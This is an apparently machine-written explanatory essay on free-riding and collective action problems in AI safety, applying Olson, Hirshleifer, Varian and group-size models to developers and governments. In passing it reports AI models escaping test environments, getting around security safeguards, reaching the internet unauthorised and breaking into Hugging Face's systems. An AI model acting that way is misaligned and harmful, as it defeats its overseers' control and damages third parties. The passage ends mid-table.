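# Free-riding and collective action problems among states and firms developing AI

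## What free-riding means when states and firms build advanced AI

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Economists and political scientists have long studied it in trade unions, cartels and tax systems, and a smaller group of writers has applied the same theory to artificial intelligence. They focus on safety effort, meaning anything costly that a developer or government does to lower the chance of serious harm from AI, whether research, testing, security, or developing more slowly. Much of the benefit of this effort goes to people who did not contribute to it.

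A developer might find a weakness in the methods it uses to keep its models under human control. Repairing it would occupy the developer's best engineers for three months and delay its next model by as long, while rivals kept training theirs. The repair would work on every company's models, and once it was published, anyone could copy it, so competitors could soon match the safer product. If the developer doesn't do the work, one of those competitors might, and the developer could then copy the published repair.

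In November 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, while smaller-scale research continued and made up part of the lost time. In September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had held back training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz noted that both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down.

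### Two developers and a shared benefit

A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. National defence is the textbook case. A published safety technique comes close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts on other companies adopting such techniques. The philosopher Tim Juvshik calls AI itself a public good in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* (2023), but that stretches the term, since a company can refuse to sell access to its model. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits the definition better, because a company that helps prevent one cannot easily exclude anyone from the benefit.

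Suppose two developers, A and B, can each do one piece of safety work. Each piece costs the developer that does it 6 units and gives A and B a benefit of 4 units each.

| | B does the work | B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the work** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **A keeps training** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If A and B both do the work, each receives two benefits of 4, pays 6 and gains 2. If only A works, it pays 6 for a benefit of 4 and loses 2, while B gains 4 without paying anything. A does 2 better by training than by working, whether B works (4 rather than 2) or trains (0 rather than −2). B faces the same payoffs, so both train and get 0, although each would have gained 2 if both had worked.

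Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used that name for the developers' situation in 2026. The dilemma arises because the private return, the part of the benefit that goes to the actor who makes the effort, is only 4, less than the cost of 6, while each piece of work would bring the two developers a combined benefit of 8. The result is underprovision, the gap between the effort actors make separately and the effort that would be best for them all. Here the gap is two pieces of work, and the pair forgoes a gain of 4. The table also leaves out effects on everyone else. If each piece of work spared the public harm worth 10, the total loss would rise from 4 to 24, but neither developer would have any new reason to act.

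The events of autumn 2026 suggest that real developers do sometimes contribute, and the table shows that they would do so whenever the private return exceeds the cost. Some of Anthropic's delay plainly had a private return. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that the company's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the trained parameters of its models from theft, which a firm has reason to do even without public spirit. Another private return is recruitment. Amodei writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice when they heard this from the people they lost. This is his account of his own company, and he gives no figures for how much the effect is worth, but it is a reason to estimate the 4 in the table rather than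 assume it.

### Free-riding and racing

Free-riding means leaving safety work to others, while racing means cutting safety to get ahead of them. People often confuse the two because both result in too little safety effort, but either can occur without the other.

Firms can race even when safety work creates no shared benefit to free-ride on. Suppose the work protects only a developer's own customers from its own model, costs 6 and is worth 7 to that developer. A developer with no rival would do the work and gain 1. Now suppose there are two developers, and one that skips the work to keep training takes business worth 3 from a rival that does it. The one that skips the work ends with 3 and its rival with −2. If both do the work, each gets 1, and if both skip it, each gets 0. Each does better by skipping the work whatever the other does, so both skip it, even though both would be better off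 if they did it.

In the reverse case, two governments do not compete for any market, and each could fund and publish research on testing models for dangerous abilities. Because either could use the other's results, each waits for the other to do the research, even though waiting gives neither a lead.

Frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest current capability, usually face both at once. Adding the lost business of 3 to the original table raises the penalty for doing the safety work from 2 to 5, whatever the rival does. Juvshik described this double reward in discussing the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. A company that ignored the pause would get ahead and would later share in the safer AI that the others' restraint had produced.

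The difference between free-riding and racing affects which remedies work. A grant of 3 for safety work turns the free-rider's loss of 2 into a gain of 1, but a developer that is also in a race would still lose 2 by doing the work. A rule that makes both firms wait the same three months removes the advantage of rushing, but does not by itself make either firm spend that time on safety.

A developer that slows down for safety may get almost no private return. According to a Fudan University commentary on a proposed pause, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially, and it also fails to achieve its safety aim because the others carry on. The proposal was therefore a conditional commitment, a promise to pause only if named others do too.

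Competition also has benefits. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI in November 2026, credits it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An arrangement that stopped the race by eliminating competition would lose some of these benefits.

### Olson's three kinds of group

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson argued that sharing an interest is not enough to make people act on it (Olson, 1965). Unless a group is quite small, he wrote, or something compels or separately rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". This holds even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

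Olson's first illustration was an industry of many small competing firms. All of them want a higher price, and the price will rise only if they produce less. But each firm also wants to sell as much as it profitably can, so each prefers that the others cut production. A firm that cuts alone loses sales and hardly moves the price. AI laboratories face nearly the same problem, with training runs in place of output, when they consider pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the case for pacing in September 2026. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday. If Olson was right, these endorsements are weak evidence of what the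 laboratories will do, because each can sincerely want a slower industry and still gain most if only the others slow down.

Olson thought some groups could succeed. He distinguished three kinds of group and supported the distinction with formulas that compare a member's share of the gain with the cost.

A **privileged group** has at least one member that gains enough from the shared good to provide some of it alone. If A's benefit from each piece of work in the table above rises from 4 to 7, A does its own piece whatever B does, and B gains 4 from A's piece at no cost to itself. The good is still underprovided. A second piece, done by B, would bring the pair 11 for a cost of 6, but B would get only 4 of the 11, so B doesn't do it. Olson allowed that a privileged group might provide none of the good if several members could each provide it alone and all waited for one another, though he doubted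 they would keep making this mistake for long.

In an **intermediate group**, no member gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether any one of them contributes. If one stops, the others have to contribute more and may stop too. A member who foresees this may keep contributing. Olson called the outcome indeterminate because such a group may or may not get the good, though it never does without some coordination.

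A **latent group** is so large that one member's contribution makes no perceptible difference to any other member. Nobody reacts when a member contributes nothing, so no member has a reason to contribute. A selective incentive, which is a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributed, can get such a group to act. Olson's example was taxation. States can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

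Olson's test was whether a group's members notice each other's conduct, which he took to depend on the information they have as well as on their number. By number alone, the few frontier developers would seem to be an intermediate group, or a privileged one if some firm's private return is high enough. The billions of people who stand to lose from an AI disaster are a clear case of a latent group. But the developers may lack information about each other. Writing about Anthropic's delay, techtrenches.dev points out that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see the day training begins. If rivals cannot tell whether a developer has really slowed, they cannot reciprocate, and a handful of firms may behave much like a large group.

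### The actors in December 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Several of the Chinese companies, as well as Mistral in France, release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards. American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Axios reports that China's open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

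Four governments matter most. The United States and China have legal power over most of the firms just named. The European Union has few frontier developers but a large market, and its AI Act binds companies that sell there. The United Kingdom's chief contribution is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The EU and the UK would benefit a good deal from safety work done in California or Beijing.

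Firms and governments face somewhat different problems because firms are subject to governments. Amodei argues that only law will secure widespread compliance (UA.News), since one company that ignored the rules could put the public in danger (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Such a national law could stop free-riding among the firms it covers. No comparable authority governs states. Juvshik noted in 2023 that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free-ride and continue their own programmes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His conclusion depends on how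 long the safety problem will take to solve, and he and Amodei appear to disagree about that. States also race each other, and Amodei himself insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### How the theory reached AI

By 2019, Amanda Askell and co-authors had treated responsible AI development as a collective action problem. De Neufville and Baum (2021) published the first broad survey, *Collective action on artificial intelligence*. They found a large but scattered literature that made little use of what social scientists already knew about collective action, and they tried to provide that foundation.

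De Neufville and Baum mainly distinguished between situations where individual and collective interests diverge and those where they mostly converge. Interests mostly converge when developers try to agree on a common technical platform, since each wants the others to use the same one and the difficulty is settling which. They may diverge in a race to deploy first. Such a race might bring useful AI sooner, so De Neufville and Baum did not treat every race as dangerous. The danger arises when an actor's interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safety. They reviewed three remedies, government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the communities concerned, and judged that no single one would deal with the whole range of problems.

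Most of this early work predates the systems it is now used to explain. The review appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and the races it found in the literature were near-term military ones and long-term ones towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. De Neufville (2021), summarising the paper, called the field "still young". Later papers, such as *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), continued this work, but the older ones are more useful as a source of models than as evidence about present-day firms. They were written before there were prospectuses, training delays or rival pledges to test them against. Their question of whether a good outcome depends on the effort of a single actor or on some combination of many actors' efforts is just as relevant now.

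## Which safety efforts benefit everyone, and how they add up

In the two-developer example, every piece of safety work brought each developer 4 units. The benefits of real safety work vary much more. Some work pays for itself through sales, and some mostly protects people who will never buy anything from the developer. Contributions also combine in different ways, so a developer that does very little may hardly affect the result of one task but cause another to fail.

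### Why companies usually make safe products

Most companies spend money on safety even without an agreement with their competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, attributes this to three pressures. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one and avoid a company with a bad record. Courts can make a company compensate people it injures, and regulators can penalise it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore bears much of the cost of its own failures.

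Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers' choices have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

They thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to judge safety if one failure might be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their own models are, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it bears every cost. Regulators who know no more than the developers may be too strict or too lax, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

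Even with perfect information, companies would neglect harm to outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians as well as drivers, but only drivers could respond by buying a different car.

Their argument rests on two assumptions, both of which they questioned. They assumed that companies care only about profit, which they regarded as a worst case, and they warned that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true. They also assumed that the first company to build a system gains a lasting advantage. Research on other industries suggests that latecomers often do better, partly because they can free-ride on the leader's research. If this is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry.

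### Who gains from each kind of safety work

Improving reliability is the safety effort most like selling an ordinary product. A bank that uses a model to check loan applications will notice many of its mistakes and can switch to another supplier. Fixing those mistakes keeps the bank as a customer, so the work may well earn the developer more than it costs.

All AI developers benefit from the industry's good reputation. A company that prevents an accident also spares its rivals the suspicion and new rules that might have followed, though they contribute nothing to the effort. A breach in July 2026 illustrates some of these effects. OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and, without any OpenAI employee directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

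OpenAI faced some of the consequences, including a lawsuit that a public interest law group filed in September. Other companies were affected too. Within days, many of them signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The models that attacked Hugging Face were not open-weight, but the attack raised fears about what open-weight models might do once they caught up. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which had no part in the breach.

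In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products. The breach may not have caused the investigation, which began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Anthropic had also reported incidents of its own, in which its agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October the FTC sent both companies subpoenas, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Still, when a regulator investigates an industry's companies together, even a careful company may have to produce documents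 and pay lawyers, so it gets only part of the benefit of its own good record.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. When published, it can protect the users of every developer that adopts it. The developer that did the research keeps a head start, and its staff understand the method best. If it kept the method secret, only its own products would become safer.

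Preventing a global catastrophe benefits the most people, and the developer's share of the benefit is the smallest. Suppose that work costing 6 lowers the chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 worth of harm by one percentage point. The work is worth 100 to the world. But a developer worth 500 can't lose more than that, so the work saves it only 5 on average, and a developer interested only in profit will not do it. Askell and colleagues noted this limit, and also that some of the victims may not yet be born and cannot penalise anyone. The people who run the developer would suffer in a disaster too, which gives them a reason to do more than this sum implies.

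One safety effort can bring several of these benefits. For example, a better test of whether an agent can break out of its environment protects the developer's customers, its rivals' reputations and companies like Hugging Face.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the level of a public good does not always depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. It does for a total-effort good, but the smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, and the largest sets the level of a best-shot good.

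Suppose three developers, A, B and C, contribute 9, 6 and 1 units of safety effort. The table gives the level of protection under each rule, and how that level changes if one developer adds a unit.

| Contributions (A, B, C) | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 1 | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| A adds one: 10, 6, 1 | 17 | 1 | 10 |
| B adds one: 9, 7, 1 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| C adds one: 9, 6, 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |

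For a total-effort good, an extra unit of effort helps equally whoever adds it. For a weakest-link good, only C can improve the outcome, even if A and B double their contributions. For a best-shot good, only an extra unit from A helps, and B's existing 6 units contribute nothing.

### Who works and who free-rides

The table treats contributions as fixed, but developers choose them, and they choose differently under each rule. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out these choices for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. It assumes that each further unit of effort raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Someone who values success at *v* and pays *c* per unit of effort keeps adding effort until the next unit would bring less than it costs. This happens where *v* × P′(x) = *c*, where *x* is effort and P′(x) is the rate at which more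 effort raises the chance of success. A person with a higher ratio of *v* to *c* stops later.

Let 9, 6 and 1 now be the levels at which A, B and C would stop if each were working alone.

**Total effort.** A contributes 9, and B and C contribute nothing because that is already more than either would provide alone. The total is well short of the 16 that the three would have contributed if they had ignored one another. It is also too low for the group, since A does not count what B and C would gain. Varian found that the person who does the work may not be the one who can do it at the lowest cost. If success is worth 12 to A and 4 to B, while a unit of effort costs A 3 and B 2, A does everything because A has the higher ratio of benefit to cost.

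**Weakest link.** A and B gain nothing by doing more than C, and C won't go above 1. All three may settle at 1, the best they can reach without an agreement, or lower, even at 0, if each expects the others to do little. A and B might gain by paying C to do more. If all three had the same values and costs, their separate choices could produce the best level for the group, because each would have to contribute its own share of any increase. Free-riding would then disappear, though they could still fail if they distrusted each other.

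**Best shot.** Varian concluded that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, as with total effort. This is too simple when two contributors are similar. Suppose A values a level of 9 at 20 and a level of 6 at 16, and each unit costs A 1. Working alone, A prefers 9, which leaves it 11, to 6, which leaves it 10. But if B already provides 6, A gets 16 without contributing. To raise the level to 9, A would have to provide all 9 units itself and would end up with 11, so it does better by leaving the work to B. With total effort, A could add just 3 units to B's 6 and end up with 17, so it would contribute.

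The order in which developers act can change the result. Suppose A can publicly commit to contributing nothing before B decides. With the same values, B then provides 6 even in a total-effort task, and A gets 16 instead of the 11 it would get by providing 9 alone. The total level falls from 9 to 6. Varian showed that acting in turn never raises the level of a total-effort good and sometimes lowers it. Taking turns helps with a weakest-link good, because whoever goes first can expect the others to match its contribution up to the level they are willing to provide.

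Theory predicts the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and laboratory experiments support much of this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), people who contributed in turn behaved much as the theory predicted under all three rules for combining contributions. When they contributed at the same time, without seeing what the others did, their behavior only partly matched the theory. The experiments did not test competition for customers, which gives AI developers another reason to hold back.

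### Research, security, pacing and incident reporting

Few safety tasks fit one type perfectly, but Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues roughly classified some of them in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partner organisations. They treated shared standards for assessing safety as a total-effort good, and basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-link good. Their examples of best-shot goods were breakthroughs such as better formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system will behave.

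**Published research** is a best-shot good when one discovery solves the problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception by a model, a second, weaker method adds little. But most research consists of partial results, failed attempts and checks of other people's work, which add up more like a total-effort good. Developers also have to use the research. If two developers adopt an effective method and a third ignores it, the third developer's models are still unsafe.

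**The security of model weights**, the trained parameters needed to run a model, is close to a weakest-link good, because a thief who wants a certain level of ability can target the developer that guards it least. Guarding weights also protects a developer's trade secrets, so developers with valuable models have more private incentive to do it than those with less to lose. The danger is a developer whose model is powerful but whose business gives it little reason to pay for protection. Open-weight models limit what this security can achieve. Perrigo wrote in July 2026 that many people put them three to six months behind the best closed models. If they are right, even perfect security at every closed laboratory would delay a thief's access to a given ability by only about that long.

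Varian also considered a defender facing an attacker. If defence costs little relative to the value of what it protects, and attack costs more relative to what the attacker would gain, the attacker gives up and the defender has to do only enough to deter it. In the opposite case, the defender has to do all it can and the attacker keeps trying. The effort needed to protect an AI model therefore depends partly on how much an attacker values it.

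**Pacing** is a weakest-link good only if the developers are close together, in which case the one that slows down least may be the first to build a dangerous system. Suppose A, B and C would otherwise build such a system in months 12, 14 and 20, and they delay by 9, 6 and 1 months. They now reach it in months 21, 20 and 21. The first dangerous system arrives in month 20 instead of month 12, a gain of eight months even though C delayed by only one. Another month's delay by A would gain nothing, since B would still get there in month 20, but another month's delay by B would gain one month. A leader's pause therefore delays the first dangerous system only until the next developer catches up, and after that the next developer's conduct matters more. The gain could be larger if the others depend on copying the leader, or smaller if they speed up when they see a chance to overtake it.

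**Incident reporting** is mostly a total-effort good. Each report of an agent's misbehaviour adds to what other developers know, although a tenth report of the same fault adds less than the first. Varian's prediction that one contributor does all the work fails here, because OpenAI cannot report an incident that only Anthropic knows about. A developer can still free-ride by reading its rivals' reports and publishing none of its own. Publishing a report may also expose a company to lawsuits and investigations, while its rivals learn from its mistake. Walker wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents, some of which the public had not known about. This suggests that the public record was far from complete, but the number alone does not prove that the companies were concealing anything, because they may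 not yet have known which incidents were serious.

The type of task affects where help should go. Extra money for the best laboratory may pay for a research breakthrough, but it will do nothing for security if thieves can get an equally capable model from a careless competitor. For a weakest-link task, careful developers may gain more by helping a careless one than by improving their own work.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

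Blomquist and colleagues cautiously argued for calling AI safety a global public good. Markets will underprovide it, as will governments acting separately, so the label gives governments a reason to fund it and to coordinate with each other. It also suggests that they can look to existing arrangements for climate and public health.

Safety itself is distinct from the means of producing it. Computing power and skilled researchers are not public goods, since one laboratory's use of them leaves less for another. A developer may also keep a safety technique secret, at least for a while. Some techniques also make models more capable. For example, a tool that reveals how a model reaches its answers could help a developer control it, but could also help a rival build a stronger one. A government that wants to share safety work may therefore hesitate to share these tools with a competitor. Test protocols,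 shutdown mechanisms and plans for responding to incidents are easier to share because they reveal less about how to build a powerful model.

The main objection, which Blomquist and colleagues raised themselves, is that the label hides who creates the risk. A few companies and countries are building the most advanced systems. Describing safety as a good for everyone can make it sound like everyone's job, and the companies best able to prevent harm may then feel less responsible for doing so. Poorer countries made a similar complaint in climate negotiations, since they had emitted little but were expected to share the burden of cutting emissions. Negotiators settled on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

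The same safety work can be both a public good and a way to prevent harm the developer would otherwise cause, but who pays for it depends on which description people use. Suppose a developer could spend 6 on containing its agents, which would save it 2 and save outsiders 10. The work is worth doing because it saves 12 in total, but the developer would lose 4 by doing it. If outsiders treat containment as a public good, they might pay the developer 5, which leaves the developer 1 better off and the outsiders 5 better off. If they treat an escape as harm the developer has caused, they might instead charge it 10 for failing to contain its agents. Either arrangement makes containment worthwhile for the developer. But under the first, the people at risk pay the company that endangers them, and a company that expects such payments has less reason to avoid building dangerous systems.

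The label therefore fits research and testing tools that many countries could use and that no single developer has a duty to supply, and public money makes sense for these. It fits a developer's work to contain its own agents much less well. Hugging Face would have benefited from better containment at OpenAI in July 2026, but that is a weak reason to ask Hugging Face to help pay.

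## How the number of actors changes the shortfall

Olson claimed that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". If this holds for AI, every new laboratory or government worsens the shortage of safety effort. Later economists found that whether the claim holds depends on how a new member affects the existing members' benefit and on how fast the cost of effort rises.

### What one member will pay for

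Olson wrote T for the amount of a shared good, C for its total cost, V_g for its value to the whole group and V_i for its value to one member. That member's share of the benefit is F_i = V_i / V_g. The member keeps paying for more of the good until the next unit would bring it less than the unit costs, so it stops where

F_i × (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT

Here dV_g/dT is the extra benefit to the group from a little more of the good, and dC/dT is the extra cost. The best level for the group is where dV_g/dT = dC/dT, whatever the value of F_i. A member who gets a fifth of the benefit (F_i = 1/5) therefore stops contributing when another unit would still benefit the group by five times its cost.

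Suppose G units of safety effort (G replaces T here) are worth 100 × √G to all developers together, and each unit costs 1. The square root makes later units less valuable, so the first 100 are worth 1,000 and the next 100 only about 414. An extra unit is worth 50/√G to the group, so the best level is 2,500, where that value equals the cost of 1. If N equal developers split the benefit, each gains only 50/(N√G) from an extra unit that costs it 1, so total effort stops at 2,500/N².

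| Developers | Total effort | Share of the best level | Group's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 100% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 625 | 25% | 1,875 |
| 5 | 100 | 4% | 900 |
| 10 | 25 | 1% | 475 |

These are totals for the whole group, so one of two developers could make all 625 units while the other makes none. The gain falls more slowly than the effort because the first units do the most good. Ten developers together make 1% of the effort that would be best for the group but get 19% of the best gain.

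How steeply output falls depends on the assumption that the benefit grows with the square root of G. If the benefit were instead 2,500 times the natural logarithm of G, the best level would still be 2,500, but ten developers would together make 250 units instead of 25. Output falls as the number of developers grows under either formula. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for real laboratories.

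A member also has to decide whether to provide any of the good. Under Olson's test, it will do so if F_i exceeds C/V_g, meaning that its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Olson expected the first unit to be unusually expensive, since a group may have to set up an organisation before it can produce anything. Suppose developers need a secure testing site, which costs 60, before they can do any safety work. A developer paying for everything alone would gain 2,500/N² before the cost of the site. With six developers, this gain is about 69, so one of them would still go ahead. It falls to about 51 with seven, so none would, and total effort would drop from 69 units to zero.

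The shortfall disappears if members share the cost of each extra unit in the same proportion as its benefit. Each of five developers would then pay a fifth of the cost and get a fifth of the benefit, and all five would want 2,500 units. Olson gave the example of a tenant farmer who uses too little fertiliser because he pays for all of it but keeps only part of the crop. If the landlord paid the same share of the fertiliser as he took of the crop, the tenant would have no reason to use too little. But someone has to collect the shares, because each developer would still rather let the others pay.

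### When newcomers don't dilute the benefit

In the table, the group's total benefit is 100 × √G however many developers there are, so each newcomer reduces the benefit left for the others. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that the amount of a shared good need not fall as the group grows if newcomers don't reduce the others' benefit.

Suppose each actor gets 50 × √G whatever the size of the group. Two actors together get 100 × √G, as before, but ten get 500 × √G. With N actors, each still stops where 25/√G equals 1, at 625 units, but the best level for the group is 625 × N².

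| Actors | Effort if they split the benefit | Best level | Effort if each gets the full benefit | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 2,500 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,500 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 25 | 2,500 | 625 | 62,500 |

Ten actors provide 1% of the best level of safety in both cases, but 25 times as much safety in the second. The 625 matters for judging the absolute risk of a disaster, and the 1% for judging how much a treaty could add.

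In this example, an actor cuts its own effort by one unit for every unit it gets from others. Chamberlin pointed out that actors usually cut back by less, because an actor that gets some safety free has more left to spend and will normally spend part of it on more safety. Economists call this an income effect. Olson had mentioned it in a footnote but left it out of his formulas.

Suppose each actor has 100 engineers, and its payoff is the number it keeps on its own products multiplied by the total number all actors assign to shared safety. An actor alone assigns 50 to safety. If others supply 10, it cuts its own contribution by only 5. Two such actors assign about 33 each, for a total of 67, and ten assign about 9 each, for a total of 91. Each actor contributes less as the group grows, but the total rises. The total still falls further short of what would be best for the group, which is 50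 engineers from each actor, or 500 from a group of ten.

Chamberlin weighed this income effect against a "congestion" effect, the loss to existing members when newcomers use up some of the good. He concluded that total provision rises with group size when newcomers take nothing from the others and falls when the benefit is limited. His model left out the cost of getting started, but he argued that group size would not affect whether anyone could bear that cost alone. In the example, an actor that gets the full 50 × √G gains 625 from paying for the work alone, which is enough to cover the testing site's cost of 60 whether the group has two members or two hundred.

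### When many hands are cheaper

A group often has an opponent. For instance, some people want stricter rules for AI developers while others want weaker ones, and the government's choice depends partly on how hard each side pushes. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray studied such contests in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). They assumed that a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort on all sides, and that each member chooses its own effort, taking everyone else's as given.

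Whether size helps a group in the contest depends on how much of the prize its members have to divide and how quickly additional effort becomes harder for each member to supply. As the group grows, each member's share of a fixed subsidy shrinks, but the value of a legal right to each member does not. A lobbyist who can borrow freely pays about the same for the thousandth dollar as for the first, but a volunteer's tenth hour in a day is much harder to give than the first.

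Esteban and Ray's equations give the larger group's chance of winning when a group of two competes with a group of eight.

| Cost of one more unit of a member's effort | Members divide the prize | Each member gets the full prize |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% | 50% |
| Rises in proportion to the member's effort | 50% | 67% |
| Rises with the square of the member's effort | 61% | 72% |

Olson's prediction holds clearly only in the top left cell, where each member of the larger group expects a small share of the prize and spreading the effort among more people doesn't reduce the total burden. When each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, eight people making small efforts can outdo two making large ones. If the burden rises faster than in proportion to effort, the larger group wins more often even when its members must divide the whole prize.

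Between these extremes, Esteban and Ray give a condition that is enough for a group's chance of winning to rise with its size:

θ ≥ 1 − α

In this formula, θ is the share of a member's reward that does not shrink as the group grows. The elasticity α is the percentage rise in the cost of an extra unit of effort when effort rises by 1% (if it varies, α is its lowest value). If α is 0.4, larger size helps when at least 60% of the reward does not shrink as the group grows.

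A larger group can win more often without leaving its members better off. In the middle row, when members divide the prize, both groups win half the time, but each of the eight members gets a quarter of what each of the two gets. Esteban and Ray proved that the expected gain per member always falls as the group grows if members divide the whole prize, and always rises if each member gets all of it.

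The model implies that the general public has a better chance of securing AI safety rules than one would expect of a latent group. Citizens who campaign for the rules mostly give their time, and the rules would protect each of them however many others there were. But the model assumes that the first moment of effort is no burden, so everyone contributes at least a little. Even a small initial burden would stop members of a latent group from contributing, and citizens face one if they have to learn about AI regulation before writing to a legislator.

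Rising costs also matter when there is no opponent. Suppose developers split a fixed benefit from shared safety work, and each developer's cost for an extra unit of work rises in proportion to how much it already does. If the number of developers doubles, each gets half as much benefit from an extra unit. But each also needs to do only half as much work to reach the same total, so an extra unit costs it half as much. These changes cancel, so total effort stays the same. The decline Olson predicted is therefore more likely for safety work that developers can buy at a steady price, such as computing time for tests, than for work that relies on a few senior researchers who are already busy.

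### Experiments with groups of 4 to 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 microeconomics students at Indiana University and the University of Arizona, most of them not economics majors. Each participant joined a group of 4, 10, 40 or 100 and received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token kept in a private account earned its owner 1 cent. A token placed in a group account earned every member, including the contributor, 0.75 or 0.30 of a cent, or only 0.03 of a cent in some groups of 40.

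Since a contributed token cost 1 cent and returned at most 0.75 cents to the person who gave it, anyone who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing. The group would earn most if everyone contributed everything. Most of the experiments ran over several weeks and rewarded students with up to three points on their course grade. Ten others ran in a single session and paid cash.

In experiments by Isaac and colleagues, larger groups did not contribute less when the return per person stayed the same. With a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, there was no discernible difference between group sizes. Groups of 100 contributed roughly 30–40% of their tokens under both returns. Three cash experiments with groups of 40 produced higher contributions than the matching experiments for course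 credit, so the choice of reward does not explain the result.

These rates probably understate how willing people were to contribute. The software recorded a zero for anyone who missed a round, and in groups of 100 this happened for 35–45% of decisions in the later rounds. By the last round, 37–39% of participants in two such groups had contributed nothing. Many of the zeros may therefore have come from students who forgot to log in.

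A fixed return per person is Chamberlin's case, in which newcomers do not dilute the benefit. If each member receives 0.30 cents for every token contributed, a token earns a group of 4 a total of 1.2 cents and a group of 100 a total of 30 cents. Testing the case where members split a fixed benefit requires comparing groups of different sizes in which a token earns the same total. The published results allow three such comparisons.

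| Total earned per token | Smaller group | Larger group | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 4 people at 0.75 | 10 people at 0.30 | Consistently higher in the smaller group |
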